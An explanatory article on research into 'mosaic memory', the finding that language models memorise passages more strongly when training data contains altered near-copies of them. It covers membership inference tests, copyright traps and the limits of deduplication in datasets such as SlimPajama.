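# Mosaic memory: Imperial College research on how language models memorise near-copies of text

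## Repeated text, deduplication and the first test of near-copies

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Along with the general patterns of language, it memorises some passages from its training data. For several years researchers linked this memorisation to passages that are repeated many times word for word. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a model also memorises a passage better when its training data includes versions of it with some tokens replaced, inserted, removed or reordered. They called this mosaic memory, and the altered versions fuzzy duplicates, or near-copies.

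Igor Shilov, Matthieu Meeus and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye belong to the Computational Privacy Group at Imperial College London. De Montjoye, a professor in the Department of Computing, led the work. Their finding concerns a common safeguard for personal data and copyrighted text. "The assumption has been that removing exact copies from training data prevents memorisation," Meeus said in Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026).

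Memorisation here means that a model has retained a specific training passage. This shows in the unusually high probability the model gives the passage, or in its ability to reproduce it. To measure the effect cleanly, researchers write artificial passages called canaries and plant some of them in the training data, keeping others out. A membership inference attack then uses the model's outputs to guess which canaries were in the data. The simplest attack looks at the model's loss on a passage of L tokens,

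loss = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it),

which is low when the model finds the passage unsurprising. Some text is easy for any model, though, so a refined version, the ratio attack, divides this loss by the loss of a second model. The usual score for an attack is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

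### Exact repetition as the explanation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave strong evidence that models memorise more of the text that is repeated exactly in their training data. The researchers took passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection, and gave their openings to GPT-Neo models trained on it. They counted a passage as extractable if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They drew 1,000 passages for each band of repetition, up to about 900 occurrences, and the extractable share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. As a check, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, against 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memory.

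In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied what models write without a prompt. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Membership inference also worked better on repeated passages, with an AUC as high as 0.90 for passages with many copies and close to chance for passages that occurred once. The researchers counted only identical sequences, reasoning that an attacker wants the exact string, such as a social security number. This suited their purpose but left out any contribution from near-copies.

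Removing repeated text from training data reduced memorisation, as expected if repetition causes it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, before and after deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages. Over 1 per cent of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original data belonged to runs of 50 or more copied from that data. Deduplication cut this about tenfold. When Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models on longer passages, they found about 20 times less copied text after deduplication.

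Developers quickly adopted deduplication. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on the open model of that name, every larger model publicly known at the time, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, either used some deduplication or had too little published about its data to tell. The paper recommended deduplication for any model in production, even if it didn't improve performance, because it reduced the leakage of training data.

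Carlini and colleagues also tested the models trained on deduplicated C4, using passages that had been frequent in the original version. Removing exact repeats lowered the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for passages with fewer than 35 original copies. But it did not help for passages with more than roughly 100 copies, and those with at least 408 remained easier to extract than the rest. The researchers suspected that the filters had missed some copies, since text that counts as a duplicate under one valid definition may not count under another.

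### How the two kinds of deduplication work

Lee and colleagues built one tool for whole documents, which tolerates small differences, and one for passages, which does not.

The document tool uses MinHash, a 1997 method for estimating how much two texts overlap without comparing them in full. It breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words, or 5-grams (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens). The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index, s, which is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two together. C4 has some 360 million documents, too many to compare pair by pair, so the tool reduces each one to a short signature. It passes the 5-grams through 9,000 hash functions, which are rules for turning text into scrambled numbers, and keeps the smallest number from each. For each function, the probability that two documents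 have the same smallest number is s.

Next the tool sorts the 9,000 minima into 450 groups of 20. It flags a pair of documents if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance that the tool flags a pair rises steeply with s, from less than 0.1 per cent at s = 0.5 to about 30 per cent at s = 0.7 and 99.5 per cent at s = 0.8. For each flagged pair, the tool then computes the true Jaccard index and the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It counts the pair as duplicates if the Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 and the distance is less than a fifth of the longer document's length. It groups linked pairs into clusters, and a developer can keep a single document from each.

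MinHash catches two travel pages that differ only in the names of the cities, but it misses a paragraph that recurs in otherwise unrelated documents, because the documents as wholes barely overlap. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array. Their tool joins the collection into one string and sorts every position alphabetically by the text from that position to the end. For the word "banana" the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, and the array records where each begins: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. When a passage occurs twice, the two endings that begin with it are next to each other in the sorted list. The tool can therefore find repeats in one pass by comparing neighbours, and it deletes those of 50 tokens or more. Sorting C4 took under 12 hours on a single large machine.

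The 50-token limit is deliberately cautious. Matches shorter than ten tokens are common in ordinary English. The researchers inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found none that were accidental, and doubled that length to set the limit. But one changed token splits a match in two, and if neither half reaches 50 tokens, both copies stay in the data.

### Copyright traps

The Imperial group turned to near-copies because exact copies had not worked for them in practice. Mapmakers used to draw fictitious streets to expose plagiarists, and *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) proposed an equivalent for text. An author hides a unique, invented passage in a work and later runs a membership inference attack on a model to learn whether the work was in its training data. Tests that rely on what a model happens to memorise already existed, but they are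 of little use on models that memorise little. Two of them scored AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52 on the model in this study.

That model was CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters. A partner team trained it from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. The group used Meta's open model Llama 2 to generate traps of 25, 50 and 100 tokens, and planted each one in a different public-domain book, between 1 and 1,000 times. They kept a matching set of traps out of the data. Earlier studies had relied on naturally occurring repeats, such as a publisher's footer, which might be both frequent and easy to predict. Because the group planted its traps at random, how often a trap appeared did not depend on how predictable it was.

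Memorisation was hard to induce. The ratio attack had an AUC of 0.52 on 50-token traps with 100 copies, and only 0.56 on 25-token traps even with 1,000 copies. On 100-token traps, its AUC was 0.64 with 100 copies and 0.75 with 1,000. For the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable wording to about 0.8 for the most surprising.

A suffix array can easily find a 100-token passage repeated a thousand times. Meeus and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, but argued that most developers removed only duplicate documents, and that removing duplicate passages took a lot of computation on terabytes of text and could harm a model at some tasks. This defence held only as long as developers left duplicate passages in place, and Shilov and colleagues later accepted that commonly used tools would trivially remove such traps.

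### The experiment of May 2024

The group next made every copy of a trap slightly different. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye further trained the finished CroissantLLM on 100 public-domain books containing 100-token traps, with ten copies of each trap. They left one copy unchanged and replaced a fixed number of tokens in each of the other nine. For each replacement, they masked the token, had RoBERTa (a model that fills gaps in text) rank the likely substitutes, and picked one at random from the top 50. They computed the attack's score on the original wording.

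A single copy gave an AUC of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Replacing four of the 100 tokens in each of nine copies lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.87, so the nine near-copies raised the AUC about nine-tenths as much as nine additional exact copies did. With 32 tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.68.

The group also varied where the replacements fell, because their position determines whether suffix-array deduplication deletes anything. The table gives the average AUC and the average length of the longest unbroken run of tokens that copies of a trap still shared.

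| Tokens replaced (of 100) | AUC, random positions | Longest shared run, random positions | AUC, even spacing | Longest shared run, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.893 | 91 | 0.903 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 80 | 0.890 | 73 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 61 | 0.861 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.840 | 42 | 0.834 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.783 | 26 | 0.754 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 14 | 0.646 | 6 |

With four replacements at random positions, the near-copies still shared a run of about 61 tokens, long enough for a 50-token filter to catch. Spacing the four replacements evenly shortened the run to about 41 tokens, which the filter would miss, and lowered AUC by less than 0.01, well within the variation between runs. An author could therefore get a trap past the standard filter and lose almost none of its effect.

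Ten copies reached 0.90 here, while 1,000 copies reached only 0.75 in the earlier study, probably because the earlier traps were scattered through 3 trillion tokens and the new ones made up a noticeable part of a short extra round of training on 100 books. The experiment therefore supports a comparison between near-copies and exact copies under the same conditions, but it doesn't estimate how many near-copies an author would need in a model trained from scratch. The comparison seems robust, because when the group changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example alters the model, overall memorisation rose or fell, but near-copies stayed slightly below ten exact copies and far above one.

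It was less clear whether the substitutes had to make sense. With eight tokens replaced, the AUC fell as the group let RoBERTa choose from longer lists that included less plausible candidates, and they concluded that coherent wording mattered. But when they compared plausible substitutes with fully random ones across different numbers of replacements, the difference was not statistically significant. In their later experiments, meaning mattered much less.

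The group posted this study on the preprint server arXiv in May 2024, as a proposal for sturdier copyright traps. In May 2025 they replaced it with a largely rewritten paper on memorisation in general. The new version introduced a measure of how much a near-copy counts towards memorisation relative to an exact copy. They presented that work on 19 July 2025 as a poster titled *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, at a workshop on memorisation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Nature Communications* published the final version on 29 January 2026. Its experiments use four other model families, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi and Llama, so its results are not a continuation of the CroissantLLM series in the table.

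## How much a near-copy adds to memorisation

The AUC of a membership inference attack is a poor unit for comparing the effect of near-copies across models, because it also depends on the model's size, the learning rate, and the length and predictability of the passage. When Shilov and colleagues planted ten exact copies of each canary in the training data of a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.61. A single copy gave the same AUC in the version with 1.3 billion parameters, and ten copies gave a nearly perfect one in the version with 2.7 billion. If near-copies give an AUC of 0.8 in one model and 0.7 in another, the gap may have nothing to do with how the models handle near-copies. The group therefore calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the near-copies in the same model.

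### Counting in exact copies

The group kept most of the May 2024 design. They randomly split 200 canaries of 100 tokens each into two equal sets. They planted one set, with nine altered copies of each canary, in 100 public-domain books totalling 8.8 million tokens, and left the other set out. The books were added to Project Gutenberg after GPT-Neo's release, so that model had probably not seen them. The group then trained a finished model on the books for one epoch (a single pass through the text). This is continued pretraining, in which a model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on new material.

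The researchers scored each original canary with the ratio attack, using Llama 2 as the second model, and ran the whole procedure five times with fresh canaries.

To convert the AUC into a number of copies, they trained further models on the same books with one exact copy of each canary, then two, and so on up to ten, without any near-copies. This gave a curve of AUC against the number of exact copies, which they smoothed lightly to reduce noise. They then found the point on the curve that matched the AUC from the near-copy experiment. It usually lies between two whole numbers of copies, ν′ and ν′ + 1, and a straight line between them gives the equivalent number of exact copies:

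ν_eq = ν′ + (AUC with near-copies − AUC at ν′) / (AUC at ν′ + 1 − AUC at ν′).

This number includes the unchanged original, which is present in every experiment. Subtracting it and sharing the rest among the near-copies gives the exact duplicate equivalent,

ρ = (ν_eq − 1) / (n_dup − 1),

where n_dup is the total number of copies, here ten. A near-copy with ρ = 1 adds as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with ρ = 0 adds nothing. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, with ten tokens replaced in each near-copy, ν_eq was 6.36. The nine near-copies had the effect of 5.36 exact ones, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. The mean over the five runs was 0.65.

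Counting in copies gives a lower estimate of what near-copies add than comparing AUCs does, because each extra copy raises the AUC less as it approaches 1. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, one copy gave an AUC of 0.61, ten exact copies gave 0.96, and near-copies with ten replacements gave 0.92. Measured by AUC, the near-copies produced 88 per cent of the gain from nine additional exact copies, but measured in copies, by ρ, they produced 65 per cent. The May 2024 experiment's figure of about nine-tenths, for four replacements, is probably too high for the same reason, since it was based on AUCs alone.

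The original is always in the data, so ρ measures how much near-copies reinforce a passage that the model has also seen word for word. It does not show whether near-copies alone would be enough for memorisation. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

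The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. Some of these had near-copies in the remaining data, some shared shorter stretches with it, and some were predictable, such as counting sequences. When the researchers also deleted text that shared shorter runs of tokens with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. This suggests that most completions depended on overlapping text, although the stricter filter may also have removed examples from which a model could learn the predictable patterns. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the deletion test on the open model OLMo-2-1B and reports that software licences and other boilerplate were typical of the passages the model had memorised. Such text often circulates in many slightly different versions.

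### Replaced, inserted and reordered tokens

In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues replaced tokens at random positions, chosen afresh for each near-copy. They drew each substitute from the ten tokens that RoBERTa ranked as most plausible. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B. The last column multiplies ρ by nine to show how many additional exact copies would have added as much memorisation as the nine near-copies.

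| Tokens replaced (of 100) | AUC | ρ | Worth of nine near-copies, in exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.895 | 0.52 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 0.856 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 | 0 |

A near-copy's effect on memorisation falls faster than its overlap with the original. A near-copy that keeps 90 per cent of the tokens has 65 per cent of an exact copy's effect, and one that keeps half has 19 per cent. Two near-copies with ten replacements each still add more than one exact copy. The group found similar results in three models from other developers: Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Across all four models, ρ was 0.60 to 0.65 with a tenth of the tokens replaced, and 0.13 to 0.19 with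 half replaced.

The results were similar whether the replacements fell at the same positions in all nine near-copies or at different positions in each. When the positions differ, the copies overlap with the original in different places, and all of them still add to the model's memorisation. The group calls this mosaic memory.

Deleting tokens from the start or end of a canary reduced ρ the least, since it left one long run intact. Deleting the same number at even intervals reduced ρ more. But with 20 tokens deleted this way, ρ was still 0.38, even though no run of more than four tokens matched the original.

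For insertions, the group cut each canary into chunks of equal length and put random tokens between them. As a baseline, they scattered the same chunks through the books so that two would rarely appear together. Scattered chunks of 20 tokens had a ρ of 0.48, because each chunk alone makes part of the canary more familiar. With the chunks in order, ρ was 0.83 with one random token between them and 0.70 with ten. The increase over the baseline comes from having the chunks together, despite the noise. In the most extreme version, ρ was still 0.21 even though a random token followed every token of the canary, leaving no two neighbouring tokens of the original side by side.

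Changing the order did more harm. The group measured disorder by the Kendall tau distance,

τ = Δ / (L(L − 1)/2),

where L is the number of tokens and Δ is the number of token pairs whose order differs from the original. A 100-token canary has 4,950 pairs. Inverting a tenth of them lowered ρ from 1 to about 0.53. Further shuffling cost comparatively little. When the group shuffled chunks of ten tokens until half of all pairs were inverted, which is about as disordered as a random arrangement, ρ was 0.44. The same chunks scattered through the books had a ρ of 0.31, so having them close together helped even in the wrong order.

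Shilov and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism explains why inserted noise reduces memorisation so little. Attention determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one. During training, the model might learn to give random insertions little weight and so connect the original tokens on either side. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it, whether by inspecting the attention weights or in another way.

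The relationship between ρ and the number of replacements held up well when the researchers changed the measurement. With 20 replacements, three different attacks gave ρ values between 0.452 and 0.455. One attack used the plain loss, and another used only the fifth of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Changing the learning rate changed the AUC a lot but had almost no effect on ρ. The GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters gave similar results, while the smallest had a slightly higher ρ. That difference is weak evidence, because the smallest model's AUC barely rises between one copy and ten, so a small error in the AUC makes a large difference to ρ.

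These checks all used continued pretraining. The canaries and their copies made up about 1 per cent of the text, far more than a single passage would in a full training run, and the group tested for memorisation as soon as the training ended. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) showed that timing can matter a lot by inserting passages at different stages of pretraining. A model trained on the passages only in the first quarter of pretraining no longer remembered them at the end. One trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model that saw them throughout. The effect of near-copies might fade faster or more slowly than that of exact copies over a long training run, and the canary experiments can't show which.

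There is some evidence from full pretraining that near-copies combine to increase memorisation. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, tried to limit memorisation with Goldfish Loss, a method that leaves some tokens out of the training objective so that the model never learns a complete passage. The method chooses which tokens to leave out based on the 50 tokens before them, so the gaps are the same in every exact copy. But a small change in those 50 tokens can move the gaps in a near-copy, and several near-copies may together train the model on the whole text. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the model, calls this sensitivity to near-copies a key limitation of the method. The report gives no equivalent of ρ, but the weakness is what mosaic memory would lead us to expect.

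### Wording or meaning

A near-copy usually resembles the original in both wording and meaning, and either could explain its effect. Shilov and colleagues concluded that memorisation is mainly syntactic, in that it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning.

The first test compared plausible substitutes with tokens drawn at random from RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000. With ten replacements, ρ was 0.65 for plausible substitutes and 0.54 for random ones. Replacing five more tokens with plausible substitutes lowered ρ to 0.52, so the choice of substitute mattered slightly less than five additional changes. But with 25 replacements the gap was still 0.11 (0.40 against 0.29), more than a third of the lower value. The gap is also an imperfect measure of the effect of meaning, because a plausible substitute keeps a sentence fluent but can reverse its sense, as when "rose" becomes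 "fell".

The group also generated canaries at higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random. At the highest temperature the canaries were close to nonsense, but ρ fell with the number of replacements just as it did for ordinary text. Near-copies can therefore reinforce memorisation of a passage that has hardly any meaning. This doesn't rule out that shared meaning adds to the effect in meaningful text.

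Paraphrases are a more direct test because they keep the meaning and change the words. The group asked three models to rephrase each canary in nine ways and used the results as near-copies. The table compares these with near-copies made by substituting random tokens, and shows the average number of single tokens, pairs and runs of four that each type shared with the original.

| Type of near-copy | ρ | Shared tokens | Shared pairs | Shared runs of four |
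|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 37 | 17 | 8 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 56 | 31 | 16 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 48 | 29 |
| 20 random replacements | 0.34 | 90 | 70 | 42 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 88 | 63 | 33 |

Paraphrases had a weak effect, which grew with the number of tokens they shared with the original. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that overlap explains most of the effect. But it doesn't explain every result, because GPT-4o's paraphrases had a higher ρ than near-copies with 25 random replacements, even though on average they shared fewer tokens, pairs and runs of four with the original. The difference may be due to meaning. It may also be due to uneven overlap, since the number of shared runs of four varied about three times as much among the paraphrases as among the random replacements, and a few nearly verbatim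 paraphrases could have raised the average effect. Either explanation is consistent with the group's claim that semantic memorisation probably plays a limited role.

The first version of *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) put more weight on semantic coherence, calling it "important for mosaic memorization". The two versions' results are compatible, since plausible substitutes increased memorisation somewhat in both. But the first version relied on a rank correlation (−0.47, between the number of candidate substitutes and the AUC), which showed that the effect was fairly consistent, not how large it was. When the group later expressed the effect as a number of exact copies, it looked small next to the effect of changing more tokens.

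A more serious doubt is that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning, as the group acknowledges. The canary experiments used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, give a reason to expect a difference in larger models. They made altered versions of 1,000 web documents, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would shift the model's parameters. In small models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents, but in more capable models they were consistently more alike.

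Kazdan and colleagues concluded that documents with the same meaning act increasingly like exact repeats as models improve. If that is right, experiments on small models understate how much shared meaning matters in training generally. It is less clear that they understate how much it matters for memorising a particular passage, which the researchers did not measure. A German translation could teach a model the content of an English page without making it more likely to produce the exact English sentences. The researchers' training runs don't resolve this either, because they used exact repeats as a stand-in for duplicates in meaning. They could not afford to train models large enough to recognise such duplicates, and the ones they trained had at most 344 million parameters.

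Text and meaning are easier to separate in computer code, because programs with different text can do the same thing. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of functions from their training data and let them write the rest. Some completions nearly matched the original text, while others had different text but behaved the same way as the original on at least 80 per cent of test inputs. The researchers then counted duplicates of each function in the training data, using 5-gram overlap to find similar text and a separate model to find code with similar meaning but different text.

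OLMo-3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was more likely to reproduce the text of Python functions with more textual near-copies, and the behaviour of functions with more duplicates in meaning. Functions whose text it reproduced had 4.8 textual near-copies on average, compared with 0.2 for functions it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour had 83 duplicates in meaning on average, compared with 14 for functions it reproduced in neither way. In a regression on both counts, textual near-copies strongly predicted textual reproduction, while duplicates in meaning had no significant effect. Duplicates in meaning were the stronger predictor of reproduction in behaviour, and textual near-copies were barely significant. The researchers found the same pattern in all five programming languages they tested.

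This is good evidence that memory for wording still depends on shared wording in a model over ten times as large as any in the canary experiments. There is weaker evidence that duplicates in meaning cause a model to memorise behaviour. Logic that appears in 83 variants is common, so a capable model might write it without having memorised any of them. The regression also did not exclude functions that an earlier version of the model could already write.

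Wei and colleagues found a similar division in ordinary text. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens that included invented biographies, and in one version every repeat of a biography was a new paraphrase. When given all but one detail about a person, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases picked the missing detail from a list 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a model trained on exact copies. When given only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better on biographies with many repeats. However, the paraphrases had to keep every name, date and other detail word for word, so the most important tokens were the same in both versions.

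Training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, gave no such benefit, and models with 1 or 8 billion parameters scored no better than chance on the original questions. The low ρ of paraphrases is therefore a poor guide to whether personal details are safe, because a model that has not memorised the sentences of a biography may still be able to give the person's date of birth.

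## Near-copies in training data and the limits of deduplication

Whether mosaic memory matters in practice depends on how many near-copies remain in real training data after developers deduplicate it. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers built it from RedPajama by removing documents whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to another document exceeded 0.8. This cut the data by almost half, so any near-copies in SlimPajama remained despite substantial filtering.

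### Searching SlimPajama

Comparing every passage with every other would have taken far too long, so the group searched for near-copies of only a small number of target passages. They first built a suffix array to find every run of 100 tokens that occurs more than once. They then chose 100 at random from the runs with about 1,000 exact copies, leaving out passages with fewer than 46 distinct tokens, such as long stretches of blank space. They also chose 100 passages with about 100 exact copies and 100 with about 10,000.

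Next they moved a 100-token window through the data one token at a time, and recorded every window within a Levenshtein distance of 50 tokens of a target. To save time, they calculated the distance only if the window and the target had at least 50 tokens in common. This shortcut misses no near-copies, because two 100-token passages that share fewer than 50 tokens must be more than 50 edits apart. Neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely, so the researchers counted each token towards only one near-copy.

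Even so, scanning 5 per cent of the data took 96 hours on 80 processors. The group extrapolated from this sample to the whole dataset, which is reasonable because SlimPajama is in random order and the exact copies, whose positions the group knew, were spread fairly evenly.

"Mosaic memory" uses Levenshtein distance because it correlated closely with ρ across the paper's canary experiments. A replaced or inserted token adds one edit, and a moved token adds two (a deletion and an insertion), so the distance grows with every kind of change that weakens memorisation. Measures that only count shared tokens put a shuffled passage at distance zero from the original, although shuffling can halve ρ.

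The 13-gram Jaccard index, by contrast, understates how much near-copies contribute to memorisation. A 100-token passage contains 88 overlapping runs of 13 tokens, and one changed token in the middle breaks 13 of them. Seven evenly spaced changes break all 88, so the index falls to zero, the score for completely different passages. Yet a near-copy with seven replacements contributes well over half as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

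On average, a passage with 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 near-copies within a distance of 14, and over 20,000 within 50. At distances up to 14, ρ was between 0.6 and 1 in the canary experiments, so the 4,000 closest near-copies may well add more to memorisation than the 1,000 exact ones. Near a distance of 50, ρ was between 0.2 and 0.4.

The group also counted near-copies by Hamming distance, which compares two passages position by position. This gave about 3,000 within a distance of 20 and 8,000 within 40. The counts are lower because a single inserted token shifts everything after it out of alignment.

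The table compares the three groups of target passages. The last two columns give the Levenshtein distance at which the combined number of exact copies and near-copies reaches two and ten times the number of exact copies.

| Exact copies of each target | Passages in SlimPajama with at least this many | Distance at which the total doubles | Distance at which it reaches ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
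| 100 | over 50 million | 8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | over 700,000 | 5 | 24 |
| 10,000 | over 30,000 | 11 | not reached by 50 |

Many near-copies come from templates. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, differ only in the name and a few details. Other near-copies are software licences with small formatting differences and nearly word-for-word book excerpts.

These counts do not describe typical text, because the group chose passages with many exact copies, expecting these, unlike passages chosen at random, to have many near-copies too. Licences and templates are rarely sensitive. A medical note or a home address may appear only once or a few times, and the search gives no estimate of how many near-copies such text has.

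### Testing the near-copies from SlimPajama

The group then checked whether real near-copies affect memorisation the way artificial ones do. They sorted the near-copies by distance into bands of ten and kept only targets with at least nine different near-copies in the same band. This left 50 of the 300 targets, which they used as canaries for GPT-Neo 1.3B in the same way as before.

ρ was 0.71 for near-copies at distances of 1 to 10, 0.67 at 21 to 30, and 0.32 at 41 to 50. The decline supports the use of Levenshtein distance, but the individual values are uncertain with so few canaries. The middle value is also much higher than the 0.40 for artificial near-copies with 25 replacements. Real edits may be more clustered, which would leave longer stretches intact, or the difference may be noise. GPT-Neo had also probably seen some of these widely copied texts before the experiment, unlike the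 invented canaries.

### What passage-level deduplication leaves

SlimPajama's makers removed only duplicate documents. To estimate what a 50-token passage filter would also remove, Shilov and colleagues counted a near-copy as removed if it shared a run of 50 tokens with its target. By this estimate, the filter would remove many of the closest near-copies but leave an average of about 2,500 per target within a distance of 20, and 6,000 within 30.

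These numbers are approximate because the group did not deduplicate the whole dataset, which would have taken a lot of computation. A real filter would also catch near-copies that share a run of 50 tokens with each other or with some other text, so it might leave fewer near-copies. But it would delete only the shared run, and the rest of each near-copy could still contribute to memorisation.

At these distances ρ was above 0.3. The remaining near-copies of a passage might therefore have the effect of

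2,500 × 0.3 = 750

exact copies, which is not far below the 1,000 that the filter was meant to deal with. This calculation assumes that an effect measured with ten copies adds up over thousands. Nobody has tested that in pretraining, and the effect of each near-copy could shrink as their number grows.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that many weak near-copies can together cause a model to memorise a text. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models were very unlikely to have seen, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half the tokens in every version with random ones. After a short round of further training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original text word for word, although the original was never in the training data. But the further training used only altered versions of one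 text, whereas in pretraining the near-copies are scattered among billions of other passages.

### Stricter matching and its costs

A filter could catch more near-copies by deleting shorter shared runs. With a limit of 20 tokens instead of 50, it would remove most of the near-copies that contribute most to memorisation, but thousands per target would remain at distances of 20 to 50, where ρ is at least 0.2. Shorter limits also delete more ordinary phrases and leave gaps in the middle of more documents.

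Matching by Levenshtein distance would avoid the dependence on unbroken runs, but it takes far more computation. At the speed of the SlimPajama search, scanning the whole dataset for near-copies of a few hundred passages would take about 80 days on the same machine. A full deduplication would have to compare all passages with each other. Removing every near-copy would also delete useful information. If a developer kept only one of the French commune articles, the training data would lose the facts about all the other communes.

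Shilov and colleagues suggest that stricter matching of wording might still make training more efficient. Earlier work on semantic deduplication, which removes texts with similar meanings, reported efficiency gains of up to 15 per cent for small models. Because memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens, the group expects that removing texts with similar wording could work better, but did not train any models to test this.

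Most recent pipelines still look for near-copies only between whole documents. *FOLD* (2026), a paper on deduplicating datasets that keep growing, lists MinHash and similar methods as the usual choice in tools such as DataTrove and NeMo Curator. Its method speeds up the search but still measures similarity with the Jaccard index.

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual web dataset deduplicated using MinHash with 5-grams and 14 groups of eight hash values. These settings flag about 92 per cent of document pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 56 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.7. The pipeline keeps one document from each cluster, but later repeats some documents according to how many duplicates they had. This repetition improved the models, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little. Deduplicating to improve quality can therefore conflict with deduplicating to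 limit memorisation.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds candidate pairs with MinHash and checks them with edit distance, as Lee and colleagues' document tool does. Both therefore miss a near-copied paragraph in two otherwise different documents.

The pipeline described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, comes closest to matching near-copies of passages. It first removes exact and near-identical documents, then deletes repeated passages with a "fuzzy suffix array". This method still relies on finding repeated strings, so it would probably miss near-copies with small changes throughout.

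### Confounding in studies of natural duplicates

Near-copies also complicate research on memorisation. Many studies take passages that happen to occur several times in a training dataset and test whether the model has better memorised the ones with more copies. If the passages also have near-copies, these may cause some of the effect that researchers attribute to exact repetition.

In the May 2024 version of their paper, Shilov and colleagues looked for near-copies in the Pile, the dataset behind several of the best-known results. They used a version without its copyrighted parts, about 80 per cent of the original, and sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that occurred between 32 and about 1,000 times. Almost 15 per cent had a near-copy that differed in one token, and almost 30 per cent had one that differed in at most four. The true shares are probably higher, because the group searched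 for near-copies only among passages that occurred at least twice.

The near-copies were unevenly distributed. For a tenth of the passages, near-copies within four tokens outnumbered exact copies. If a passage has 32 exact copies and 32 such near-copies, each with a ρ of about 0.8, its effective number of copies is nearly 58. A study that counts only the exact copies will overestimate how much each one adds.

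The finding that repetition increases memorisation still holds, and experiments with planted canaries confirm it. The shape of the relationship may also hold. If near-copies always doubled the effective number of copies, the logarithmic curve that Carlini and colleagues found would shift but keep its slope. The slope would be wrong if the ratio of near-copies to exact copies changed with the number of exact copies, as it did in SlimPajama. Passages there with 100 or 1,000 exact copies reached ten times that number once near-copies were included, while those with 10,000 did not.

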